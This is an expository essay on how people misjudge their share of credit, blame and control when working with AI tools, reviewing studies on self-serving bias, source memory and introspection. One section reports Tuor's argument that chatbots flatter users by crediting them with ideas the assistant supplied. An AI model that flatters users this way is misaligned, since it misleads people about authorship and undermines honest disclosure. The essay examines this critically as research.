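Ben claims far too much but doesn't care how the report went down. Carla is right on average, and wrong every single time.

Anna's 30% share depends on how contributions are counted, and people can reasonably disagree about that (a later section compares several rules). If another rule put her share at 50% in every session, she would overclaim by 15 points after a success and underclaim by 5 after a failure, but the self-serving effect would still be 20 points. Researchers can therefore measure the effect without settling her true share, as long as that share was the same in both kinds of session.

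In ordinary work, a person's real share in the successes often differs from their share in the failures. If Anna tries harder on the reports that turn out well, her real share might be 40% for the successes and 20% for the failures, and a 20-point gap between her claims would be accurate. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who is told that the work succeeded.

### Self-image or expectation

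One explanation for the gap is that people want to think well of themselves, and blaming a partner for a failure hurts less than blaming oneself. Miller and Ross (1975), in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality*, doubted that the evidence required this explanation. The experiments they reviewed gave good support for people taking credit for success, but little for people denying blame for failure. They argued that ordinary reasoning could produce the pattern without any wish to look good. People usually intend and expect to succeed, so they see a success as the result of what they did and a failure as the result of something that got in the way. They also noted that people judge their control by how often they get the result they want, as the students with the button and the light did.

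To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary what people expect separately from what happens. Everyone could do the same task with the same AI tool, after half of them had heard that people usually do well at it and the other half that people usually do badly. The experimenter would then tell a random half of each group that their work had succeeded. In idealised form, the predictions are:

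| | People who expect success | People who expect failure |
|---|---|---|
| **If they protect their self-image** | Claim more after success | Claim more after success |
| **If they reason from expectation** | Claim more after success | Claim more after failure |

Real results would be harder to interpret, because telling people to expect failure also lowers the threat to their self-image. Failing at something that everyone fails at isn't very embarrassing. The experimenter could vary the threat too, by telling some people that the task measures their intelligence and others that it tests the software. If both groups expect to do equally well but the gap is wider when intelligence is at stake, self-image plays a part. The experimenter could also ask spectators to divide the credit. They have no self-image to protect, so if they divide it the same way as the people who did the work, the result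 can be explained without that motive.

The expectation explanation is more complicated for AI tools, because a user who expects a good report because the tool is good has no particular reason to credit herself for it. Expecting success should lead her to claim more credit only if she expects it because of how she uses the tool.

### Remembering one's own part

Anna claims 45% even of the reports that failed, and neither self-image nor expectation explains why she would take too much of the blame. *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (Ross and Sicoly, 1979) offers an explanation that covers both good and bad outcomes. Ross and Sicoly asked 37 married couples how responsible each spouse was for various household activities, and the spouses' claims tended to add up to more than the whole. This was also true of some unwelcome activities, such as causing arguments, which is hard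 to explain by vanity. Ross and Sicoly argued that people remember their own contributions more easily than their partner's and judge their share by what comes to mind.

An AI user is in a similar position, or a worse one. She remembers typing her request four times, but she never saw most of what a coding agent did in the hour it ran. If her claim rests on what she can recall, she should overclaim whether the program works or not. On the other hand, the tool's finished text is usually right in front of her when she answers, while the drafts she threw away are not. So the memory explanation doesn't clearly predict overclaiming for every kind of tool. (Whether she remembers who supplied a particular idea is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

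Ross and Sicoly could detect overclaiming without a record of who did what, because if two people each claim to have done 60% of the washing-up, at least one of them is claiming too much. A chatbot doesn't provide an independent estimate worth adding to the user's, so researchers studying AI tools need such a record.

### From blaming the computer to blaming oneself

In *Are computers scapegoats?* (1998), Moon and Nass reported that people who worked on a task with a computer tended to take credit when the task went well and blame the computer when it went badly. The tendency was weaker when the computer's messages matched the person's personality. These results are not evidence about current tools, because computers at the time displayed scripted text and could not write a report for someone.

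According to *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), a 2025 study by Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso found that people tended to share responsibility with everyday AI systems after good outcomes. After bad outcomes, they tended to hold one party responsible, but not consistently the AI.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the scapegoat idea. In four experiments with a total of 1,801 people, participants read about a team that processed bank loans, made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. An investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not identify which member was at fault. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two members.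 In some versions participants imagined being on the team, and in others the human was somebody else.

The figures below are the responsibility, out of 100, that participants gave to the human, or to the first human in an all-human team. The effect size *d* is the difference measured in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Person judged | Partner is an AI | Partner is human | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
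| **1 (302 people)** | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| **2 (602 people), serious harm** | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| **2, minor harm** | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| **3 (296 people)** | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| **4 (601 people)** | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| **4** | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

(For serious harm, the paper gives the average with an AI partner as both 64.59 and 65.59. The lower figure fits its other results better.)

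In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI, even when they themselves were that human. This challenges the expectation that users will blame the AI for their failures. The experiments were not preregistered, but the effect appeared in all of them and was at least moderate in size in all but the first.

Nyilasy and colleagues found little sign that people took the blame because working beside an AI threatened their sense of worth. People with an AI partner reported no significantly greater threat than people with a human one, and those who felt more threatened took slightly less responsibility. Autonomy, meaning how independently each member seemed able to act, was a more likely explanation. Participants saw the human as much more autonomous than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point shift. However,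 that test used only judgements about another employee, and the researchers measured autonomy rather than varying it.

### Half of the comparison

All of these stories end in failure, so they can't show whether people claim more after success. Suppose that people with a human partner claim 60% after a success and 45% after a failure, and that people with an AI partner claim 55% after a failure. The experiments would have picked up those ten extra points. But the self-serving effect with an AI depends on what people claim after a success:

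| Claim after success with an AI | Self-serving effect with an AI | Compared with a human partner (15 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 points | Smaller |
| 70% | 15 points | The same |
| 80% | 25 points | Larger |

The middle row is plausible. If people see the human as in charge of a human-AI team, they may attribute all of the team's outcomes more to that human, including its successes.

The fourth experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues suggests that their effect occurs alongside the self-serving bias, although they describe it as strong enough to overcome that bias. With an AI partner, participants gave themselves 8.5 points less responsibility than they gave another employee in the same position. With a human partner, they gave themselves 9.8 points less. The difference between these figures was not significant, so the bias seems to have been about as strong as usual with an AI partner,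 but starting from a higher level of responsibility.

The answers may also be a poor measure of how much of the work people thought they had done. A loan officer, for example, can hold herself responsible for the AI's mistake because checking its work was her job.

Also, nobody in these experiments had processed a loan. Accepting blame for an imaginary discrimination case has no consequences and may feel like the decent thing to do. Someone whose job depends on the outcome could accept more blame or less.

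### When the cause is hard to find

Parakh and Feigh watched people respond to real failures, though only in a game. Twenty-six players commanded a small naval force, and once a minute they decided how many of their five aircraft to send to attack or defend. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for attack, and another how many for defence. Each decision affected what the player could do later, so it was hard to tell which decision had caused a loss.

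The timing of the defence mattered most. Players scored better when they sent their defenders late and a few at a time, whereas the defence adviser tended to send them immediately and all together. The timing of the attack mattered less, but after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. They were more likely to keep the same attack timing after a good game (p = .002).

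A change of tactics is weak evidence for Parakh and Feigh's conclusion that players blamed the wrong AI adviser. Their analysis left out the players' answers to questions about each adviser. Attack and defence also drew on the same five aircraft, so players who held back the attack may have been saving aircraft for defence, as the researchers suggest. And they judged players' corrections against the strategy that scored best, which they could not prove was optimal.

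The safer conclusion is that people revised more after failure, and often changed something that mattered little. The study didn't measure how much credit players gave themselves. But if users look for causes mainly when something goes wrong, they don't examine what they believe about their part in a success.

### Overrating the result itself

People can also misjudge how good the joint work is, which is a different mistake from claiming too large a share of it. Suppose a writer contributed 30% of a report that deserves 6 out of 10. If she thinks it deserves 9, she may state her share accurately and still overrate what she achieved.

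In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues measured this with 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult GPT-4o, a model from 2024, at least once per question. Afterwards they estimated how many questions they had got right. In the second study, the researchers also promised extra money for accurate estimates and added a group that worked without AI.

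| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1, with AI (246 people)** | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| **Study 2, with AI (245 people)** | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| **Study 2, without AI (207 people)** | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

These results don't establish that AI makes people overrate their work. The first study seemed to support that idea, because its participants showed about twice the bias of an earlier sample who had worked without AI. But the second study had its own comparison group, and people without AI overestimated their score by just as much. AI raised both the scores and the estimates by about three and a half points, so the error stayed the same. The people who rated their own technical understanding of AI most highly tended to overestimate slightly more.

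Participants in the first study also estimated how the AI would have done alone, and their answers don't look much like credit-taking. On average, they thought that they would have solved 11.6 questions alone and that the AI would have solved about 17.7. (The AI figure includes some impossible answers above 20, but groups with no sign of such answers gave almost the same average.) The AI actually averaged 13.65 when the researchers ran it 100 times. So participants overrated the AI by about four points and did not, on average, believe that they had improved on what it could do alone. Much of their overestimate of the joint score may have come from overestimating the AI.

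Newer models may answer nearly all such questions correctly, in which case an estimate of 17 would no longer be too high. People also don't always overestimate their scores. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants in all five groups underestimated their score on a six-question final test, by an average of between half a question and one question. The groups, one of which had no AI, did not differ significantly.

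Overrating the result can still affect the share people claim, because they react to the success they perceive. If half of Anna's reports fail and she knows it, her claims average 55%. If she mistakes half of those failures for successes, three-quarters of her reports look successful to her and the average rises to 60%, although she is no more self-serving than before.

### "Building on your insight"

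So far the misplaced credit has come from the user. Tuor (2026), in *Dead Cognitions*, an essay that he wrote with the chatbot Claude, argues that AI assistants encourage it. He calls the process "attribution laundering", and it goes roughly like this:

1. A user types a vague or half-formed thought.
2. The assistant works out an idea that she didn't have, and introduces it with a phrase such as "building on your insight".
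3. She comes to believe that the idea was hers.
4. Developers train assistants on people's preferences between replies, and people prefer the flattering reply, so the habit gets stronger.

This argument isn't backed by an experiment. Tuor cites research showing that chatbots flatter people and agree with them too readily, which makes the second step plausible. The third step needs separate evidence, because many users may hear such phrases as a courtesy. The phrase will also sometimes be true, since a vague remark can contain the idea that matters.

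Tuor had Claude mark his contributions to the essay in green and its own in blue, and the final text was 28% green. Claude at first gave him too much credit for noticing a gap in the literature, since Claude had done the literature review, and too little for the idea of the colours, which was his. He caught both mistakes, but he was writing about misplaced credit at the time, so he was probably more likely than most users to notice them. Even so, he writes that he is unsure where to draw the line between his part and Claude's.

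The third step would not be difficult to test. Researchers could have an assistant give two groups of users the same idea, opening with "Building on your point" for one group and "Here is another idea" for the other. They would tell a random half of each group that the finished work had done well and the other half that it had done badly, then ask everyone what share of the work was theirs. If the flattering opening raised claims like Anna's from 65% to 75% after success and from 45% to 55% after failure, it would increase overclaiming by ten points and leave the self-serving effect at 20. If it raised only the claims after success, it would increase both. Since both groups would receive the same idea, a difference between their claims could not come from what they had contributed.

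## Remembering who contributed what

People can also claim an AI tool's idea because they have forgotten where it came from, rather than because they want credit. Source memory is memory of where an idea or text came from, not of the idea or text itself. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of someone who remembers a joke but forgets who told it to them, and so tells it back to that person.

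### Working out where a memory came from

Psychologists mostly explain such mistakes with the source-monitoring account, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in full in *Source Monitoring* (1993). Memories don't usually come labelled with their origin, so people infer it from what the memory is like. According to Loterre, a database of scientific terms, people attribute a memory to a past event if it has more detail about what they perceived and felt, and about when and where it happened, and to their own imagination if it has more traces of thinking. A user will conclude that she wrote a sentence if she remembers struggling over it, and that she didn't if she remembers it appearing in a chat window.

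When these details don't show who produced the material, people rely on how familiar it is and how easily they can process it. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Memory Gap* that people can mistake this ease for a sign that they produced the material themselves. They suggest that AI text, which is usually very fluent, may be especially easy to mistake for one's own.

### Remembering the idea but not its source

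People remember what they produced themselves better than what they read or heard, which psychologists call the generation effect. In an experiment reported in *Misattributing the Source of Self-Generated Representations Related to Dissociative and Psychotic Symptoms*, participants recognised 88% of the items they had generated and 65% of those the experimenter had provided. But they were no better at identifying the source of their own items (82% correct) than the source of the experimenter's (84%).

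Producing an idea helps you remember that it was yours only if your memory of it contains something that your memories of the other party's ideas lack. Suppose a woman and her friend take turns suggesting uses for a brick. She thinks about bricks the whole time, including while he is talking, so her memory of his doorstop involves much the same thinking as her memory of her own bookend. A week later, both ideas are familiar, and she has little basis for telling whose was whose. If he had drawn his suggestions while she wrote hers down, she could use that difference to help tell them apart.

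Researchers have mostly studied one result of this confusion, inadvertent plagiarism, in which people claim someone else's idea without remembering that they had met it before. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, also looked for the opposite mistake. In one experiment, people worked in pairs and took turns naming examples of categories such as fruit or sports. Nineteen of them recalled the answers a day later and a week later, writing their own in one column and their partner's in another.

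| Share of recalled answers in the wrong column | After one day | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| **Own answers, credited to the partner** | 6.3% | 17.2% |
| **Partner's answers, claimed as own** | 9.4% | 22.1% |

Both mistakes became more common over the week, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. If vanity were the cause, people would have claimed others' ideas much more often than they credited others with their own. Hollins and colleagues also note that people keep claiming others' ideas even when experimenters reward them for not doing so.

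### Improving someone else's idea

People are more likely to claim another person's idea as their own after working to improve it. In the two studies of *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, people thought up ideas, then imagined some of the ideas they had encountered or devised improvements to them. Improving ideas doubled the rate at which people claimed others' ideas a week later. The effect was the same whether they improved the ideas for their own use or for an older adult's, so the ideas' personal relevance doesn't explain it.

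*Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises an experiment in which people falsely claimed more of other people's ideas as their own after improving them, but not after only imagining them. This happened even though the researchers asked them directly where each idea had come from.

The source-monitoring account explains well why people can mistake an idea they improved for one they came up with. They remember thinking hard about the idea and treat that memory as a sign that it was theirs. The memory is accurate, but it is of developing the idea rather than coming up with it. Chatbot users often develop ideas this way when they take a suggestion and write it up in their own words.

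### Forty ideas, one week later

Zindulka and colleagues tested source memory for work done with a chatbot. Their 184 participants, all from the US or UK, went through three steps:

1. They listed five ideas, of one to three keywords each, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans. They worked alone on half of the problems and with a chatbot on the other half.
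2. They wrote a one-sentence elaboration of each of the 40 ideas, again half of them alone and half with the chatbot. This produced all four combinations.
3. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had never seen. If they remembered working on a solution, they said whether they had come up with the idea "on my own" or "with AI support", and then answered the same question about the sentence.

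The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. To make sure people used its output, the researchers let them paste and delete text in the AI-assisted idea tasks but not type. The researchers didn't mention the memory test in advance, and fewer than one person in ten guessed what the second session was about.

Participants identified the source correctly for 65.8% of ideas and 72.8% of sentences, when guessing would have given about 50%. They did worst on ideas where they had done one step alone and the other with AI.

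| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Odds of naming the idea's source correctly, compared with all-human work | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | Person | – | 92.4% |
| **AI** | Person | 95% lower | 37.7% |
| **Person** | AI | 86% lower | 64.0% |
| **AI** | AI | 68% lower | 79.3% |

("AI" here means that the person did the step with the chatbot's help.)

When the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of a right answer were 95% lower than for all-human work, but people were still right more than a third of the time. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. They fell from 92.4/7.6, or about 12 right answers for every wrong one, to 37.7/62.3, or about 0.6, while accuracy fell by 55 percentage points. When the person supplied the idea and the AI wrote the sentence, the odds fell by 86% and accuracy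 by 28 points. The two measures differ most when people start out nearly always right. For example, a drop in accuracy from 99% to 95% is only four points, but it lowers the odds by 81%.

The accuracy rates in the table are predictions from a statistical model, whereas the overall rates of 65.8% and 72.8% are raw. For sentences, the predicted rates for all four combinations are higher than the raw overall rate. The predicted rates are therefore more useful for comparing the combinations than for knowing exactly how often people were right.

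### Which way the errors ran

Poor source memory inflates people's authorship only if they claim more of the AI's work than they give away of their own. Participants had just two answers to choose from, so the direction of each mistake is clear. These error rates follow from the model's predictions:

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Mistakes about the idea | Mistakes about the sentence |
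|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | Person | 7.6% credited to AI | 8.5% credited to AI |
| **AI** | Person | 62.3% claimed as own | 21.0% credited to AI |
| **Person** | AI | 36.0% credited to AI | 20.0% claimed as own |
| **AI** | AI | 20.7% claimed as own | 10.8% claimed as own |

When people had written a sentence themselves, they usually thought the idea was theirs too, so they were wrong about the source of most ideas that came from the chatbot. They also credited the chatbot with more than a third of their own ideas when it had helped with the sentence.

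Averaged over whether the person or the AI wrote the sentence, people claimed about 42% of the AI's ideas as their own and credited the AI with about 22% of their own ideas. For sentences, both rates were about 15%. If someone and the AI each contributed 20 ideas and 20 sentences, she would therefore claim about 24 of the 40 ideas and about 20 of the 40 sentences. She would misattribute about six sentences, but the errors would cancel out in her total.

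A second analysis, which separates remembering from guessing, also found that when people are wrong about who had an idea, they tend to credit themselves. It estimated that people who recognised a solution remembered the idea's source 39% of the time and the sentence's source 62% of the time. When guessing, they answered "with AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for sentences. The 60% figure doesn't fit well with the suggestion that fluent AI text feels like one's own. However, the estimate also draws on guesses about sentences people had never seen, and people tend to attribute unfamiliar material to somebody else.

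The experiment may overstate how often people would claim an AI's idea. The memory test showed only the sentence, not the original keywords, so people may have reasoned that any idea they had written up was probably their own. A participant could also have typed her own idea into the chat and pasted back the chatbot's version. If she later answered "on my own", the researchers would have counted it as a mistake, although it was partly true.

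Zindulka and colleagues also didn't include a human partner for comparison. An earlier experiment that Hollins and colleagues describe suggests that working with a human might have produced a similar pattern. Participants claimed their partner's ideas as their own more often than they credited their own ideas to their partner if they had improved the ideas, but the second error was more common if they hadn't. The "AI memory gap" may largely reflect how people remember joint work of any kind.

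### Being sure and being right

At the end, participants estimated how many of their answers were correct. They overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These percentages are relative, so someone who was right about 60% of the ideas would typically have estimated about 67%.

This overconfidence is fairly mild. A bigger problem is that people couldn't tell which of their answers to doubt. For ideas from all-human work, they were 10.6 points more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but for ideas from mixed work, the difference was less than two points and not significant. People who were more accurate about ideas also didn't rate their own accuracy significantly higher.

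### Declaring AI use weeks later

Long after finishing a text, a writer may have to say how she used AI. Zindulka and colleagues mention journals that require authors to disclose AI help with manuscripts drafted before the rule existed, and courts that may ask lawyers, months after a filing, which parts of it an AI wrote.

Suppose the high street writer asks a chatbot for ideas in March. She likes its suggestion of free weekend buses and writes a paragraph about them herself. In April, a newspaper wants to print her essay and asks which ideas came from AI. She remembers writing the paragraph but not the chatbot's suggestion, so she answers that the idea was hers. Her answer is false, but she believes it, so trying harder to be honest wouldn't help.

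The experiment gives a rough idea of how far to trust such an answer. Suppose someone has written up 20 ideas in her own words, ten of them her own and ten from a chatbot. At the predicted rates, she would claim about nine of her own ideas and six of the chatbot's. An idea she called her own would be hers only 60% of the time, while one she credited to the chatbot would have come from it 83% of the time. For text that people wrote themselves, an admission of AI help is then better evidence than a denial. But if only two of the 20 ideas had come from the chatbot, her claims would be right 93% of the time, because there would be few AI ideas to claim.

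An honest declaration can also give AI too much credit. Someone who had a chatbot polish her sentences may later credit it with her ideas, and lose marks or a byline she deserved.

Since Zindulka and colleagues tested everyone after about a week, their experiment can't show how quickly source memory fades. The best evidence here on delay comes from the word-listing experiment, where errors more than doubled between one day and one week. Both experiments involved dozens of small items with nothing at stake. A writer may remember where her central argument came from for much longer than where one idea among 40 came from, especially if she knows she will have to declare it.

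Some people may never have noticed the source. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 people trivia statements on simplified pages from six websites, three of which carried AI-written content. In a surprise test, people had no measurable memory that a statement had come from an AI site. They barely remembered the particular websites either, so they probably hadn't paid attention to sources. Even an explicit label can go unnoticed. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of readers whose text came with an AI label later said that it had given no source. People using a chatbot know they are using one, but they may pay just as little attention to which of its suggestions they keep.

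People sometimes conceal AI help on purpose. Zindulka and colleagues cite research in which users felt little ownership of AI-written text but still didn't name the AI as an author. A false declaration looks the same whether the person lied or forgot, so it doesn't prove dishonesty without evidence of what they remembered. Writers can avoid such memory errors by noting where each idea came from when they first use it, even if they later put it entirely in their own words.

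## Why self-reports alone cannot show the gap

Keeping notes can protect a writer from forgetting where her ideas came from. It doesn't tell her how much influence she had, because she still can't see what the tool would have done otherwise. Researchers who study AI tools often measure control by asking users to rate it. The ratings are worth having, but there is an argument that they can't show on their own whether people feel more in control than they are:

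1. The gap is felt control minus actual influence, so anyone who wants to detect it needs to know both.
2. A control rating measures felt control.
3. If researchers ask users how much influence they really had, users judge it from the cues that made them feel in control, such as a good result, fluent text and the power to reject.
4. Their answers therefore tend to repeat any error in the feeling.
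5. Asking more questions, or more people, makes the average answer more precise but doesn't remove an error that the answers share.
6. So self-reports alone can't show the gap.

### Two users who both answer six

Nadia and Tom, two invented users, each ask an AI tool for a letter to the council about saving the town's swimming pool. Nadia tells it to argue that the council should pay for repairs by selling a car park. Tom tells it to argue that swimming is good for people's health. Each letter makes the requested argument, and both users rate their control over the argument at 6 out of 7.

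A researcher then sends each of their requests to the same tool 100 times, along with 100 plain requests for a letter about saving the pool.

| | Control rating | Letters making the argument, own request | Letters making the argument, plain request | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nadia (sell the car park)** | 6 out of 7 | 96 | 4 | 0.92 |
| **Tom (swimming is healthy)** | 6 out of 7 | 96 | 93 | 0.03 |

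Tom had almost no influence over whether the letter made his argument, because the tool would nearly always have made it anyway. He couldn't have known this from what he saw. Like Nadia, he gave an instruction and got what he asked for, and neither of them saw a letter written without their instruction. Someone who has only their ratings can't tell which of them had more influence.

A rating of 6 and a ΔP of 0.03 are in different units, so the researcher can't subtract one from the other. She could instead ask Tom how many letters in 100 would make his argument with his request, and how many would with the plain one. If he says 95 and 20, he believes his ΔP is 0.75, which is 0.72 too high. She knows the size of that error only because she sent the plain request herself.

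Surveying more people would not remove a bias they all share. Suppose users' real influence merits an average rating of 3, good results lead everyone to answer three points too high, and individual answers also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the average is 1.5/√n, or 0.3 points for 25 people and 0.03 for 2,500. The larger survey gives a more precise average, but that average is still about 6. Adding questions would not remove the bias either. If a good letter raises a user's answers to all ten questions about control, the answers will agree closely and the questionnaire will look reliable, even though every answer is too high.

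### Stockings and a messy crib

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the classic evidence that people misjudge what influenced them. In one study, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position had played a part, virtually everyone denied it.

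Another of their studies more closely resembles a user crediting a phrase in her prompt. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have much the same effect.

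Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions by judging which causes seem plausible, as an outsider would, rather than by looking up the cause in memory. In another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, women read about a job applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants judged the applicant and said how each detail had affected their judgements. Observers who had not read the application guessed how such details would affect their own judgements.

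| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation between participants' reports and the real effects | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence** | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| **How much they liked her** | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| **Sympathy towards clients** | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| **Flexibility** | 0.11 | 0.77 |

(A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Each figure rests on only five details, so it is imprecise.)

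Participants correctly identified what influenced their judgements of intelligence, where most people know what ought to count, but so did the observers. Both groups made similar mistakes about the other judgements. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

They expected people to report causes correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A user's instructions are noticeable and plausible as a cause even when they made no difference, so we would expect users to credit them either way. Nadia was right to do so because her instructions mattered, but Tom was wrong because his didn't.

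### Was position the cause?

The main criticism of the stockings study is that position may not have caused the choices. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that people may have examined the stockings one after another from left to right. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that shoppers might hold off choosing early items in favour of later ones. If so, the choice depended on which pair people saw last, and someone who started on the right might have chosen the pair on the left. People could then have been right to deny that position had influenced them. But the stockings were identical, so explanations that appealed to differences between them, which Wu says people gave, were still wrong.

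People may also have given the answers they thought would be well received. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that students might have credited the crib description because the experimenters seemed to expect it. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that the evidence doesn't hold up if one accounts for such pressures. They also think the comparison with observers is confounded, since, for instance, a participant might know what influenced her and an observer might guess it.

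The studies can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life either, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations where they expected mistakes. (They add that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.)

### People who do know how they chose

More recent evidence is much more favorable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size or a film's plot. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers used the choices to estimate each attribute's actual weight and compared these estimates with the reports.

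The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes. Observers saw all of someone's choices and earned more money for accurate answers, but their average correlation was 0.17 lower than that of the people choosing for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The people choosing were often aware of how they chose, by Nisbett and Wilson's own test.

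The conditions favoured awareness, since the table named every attribute and the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how introspective people were didn't predict it. People's confidence in their self-knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it is.

An AI user might well know her own choices this accurately, and be right that she accepts suggestions for their tone and rejects them for being too long. But Tom was mistaken about the tool. He could have known exactly what he wanted and why he typed each word without knowing what the tool would have written from the plain request. Introspection couldn't have told him that, however good it was, so the case against relying on self-reports doesn't depend on Nisbett and Wilson being right.

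*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study tested whether people knew the causes of their decision, when introspection should be judged by whether they can observe the process of deciding. That may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't show that people can tell how much they influence an AI tool, because influence is a question about causes.

Even the evidence in favour of self-reports came from checking them against other evidence. Morris and colleagues could measure how accurate people's reports were because they had a record of 100 choices per person. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a paper about training people to introspect, likewise argues that researchers can only tell whether such training works by comparing people's reports with objective evidence of the mental process being reported.

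### Answering for an audience

A control rating isn't a perfect measure of felt control either. People adjust their answers to match what they think the researcher wants to hear (demand effects) or to make themselves look good (social desirability).

With AI tools, these pressures can push people's answers up or down. A consultant who sells her expertise has reason to exaggerate her control over a report, and so does a student who fears being accused of cheating. Someone who wants to seem honest or modest may understate their control. If the consultant privately feels that her control was 5 out of 7, she might say 6 to a client and 4 to a researcher who has just warned her about relying on AI.

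Researchers can test whether an audience affects the answers by telling a random half of their participants that an employer will see them and promising the rest anonymity. If the first group averages 5.8 and the anonymous group 5.1, the audience accounts for 0.7 points. Anonymous answers would then be a better measure of felt control, but they still wouldn't measure how much influence participants had.

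### Eight people and a creative tool

*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) uses ratings of this kind to evaluate the Proactive Co-Creator, a tool for making images, stories and videos. Before generating anything, the tool shows its assumptions about a request, such as that a party for cats takes place on a patio. It also asks questions with three to five possible answers. Users can correct the assumptions, answer the questions or leave a choice to the AI.

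Eight people from the researchers' institution used the tool for half an hour. They then rated its effect on their sense of agency and control from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), where 3 meant no change. The averages were 4.09 for agency and 3.89 for control. All eight said the questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did, but they were more divided about whether the work was theirs.

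These answers are reasonable evidence that most of this small group felt the tool supported their control. The comments also suggest why. One participant said the extra agency came from having a wider choice and from a system that seemed "more open to my input".

The ratings don't show whether this tool made the images depend more on what participants wanted than another tool would have. A user who chooses from a list influences which option the tool uses, but not which options it offers. One participant, who had picked from such options at every step, was unsure at the end whether the result was what they had originally wanted.

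The ratings are not evidence of an illusion either. Someone who changes the patio to a kitchen probably does change where the party takes place. Researchers could check this by generating one batch of images with that edit and one without it, then comparing how many in each batch show a kitchen.

Wang and Pushkarna call their findings exploratory, note that participants compared the tool with others from memory, and recommend controlled experiments. They also say that felt agency doesn't reliably track what each party contributed, which is one of their reasons for measuring it separately. People may also judge a tool built at their own workplace more generously, though nothing in the study shows that these participants did.

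### Noticed losses and contradictory answers

People notice some losses of control that they can see or feel. Their ratings drop when a machine responds late or visibly takes over a step, so the cues they rely on are sometimes good. But Tom never saw the plain letter that would have made his argument anyway. Felt control may track influence fairly well when the machine's part is obvious and badly when it is hidden, and a rating doesn't show which situation a user was in.

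A better objection is that contradictory answers can expose a mistake without any outside record. Suppose Tom says that his instruction decided the letter's argument, and later says that any letter about a swimming pool would mention health. Both can't be true, so a researcher can learn from self-reports alone that something is wrong with Tom's view of his influence, but not how much influence he had. Consistent answers wouldn't show that his view was right either, since a person can consistently apply a mistaken idea of how the tool works.

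Better questions may help too. In *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, Uhlmann reports Newell and Shanks's argument that more reliable and valid measures of awareness reveal more of it. Tom might report less control if, instead of the vague "How much control did you have?", someone asked him straight after the task what the tool would have written if he had requested only a letter about the pool. An experienced user who has read dozens of plain letters might even predict this well, but researchers would still have to run the tool to find out whether she was right.

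Replay interviews make people's accounts more dependable, because the recording reminds them what they typed and what the tool suggested. But the recording doesn't show what the tool would have suggested if they had typed something else. Researchers who use a recording are also no longer relying on self-reports alone.

Logs are also imperfect, since a count of the words a user typed can include wording she had no influence over. But she may rate her control higher because the letter turned out well, which wouldn't change the word count. Because the two measures have different sources of error, a discrepancy between them can reveal a problem that more control ratings would miss.

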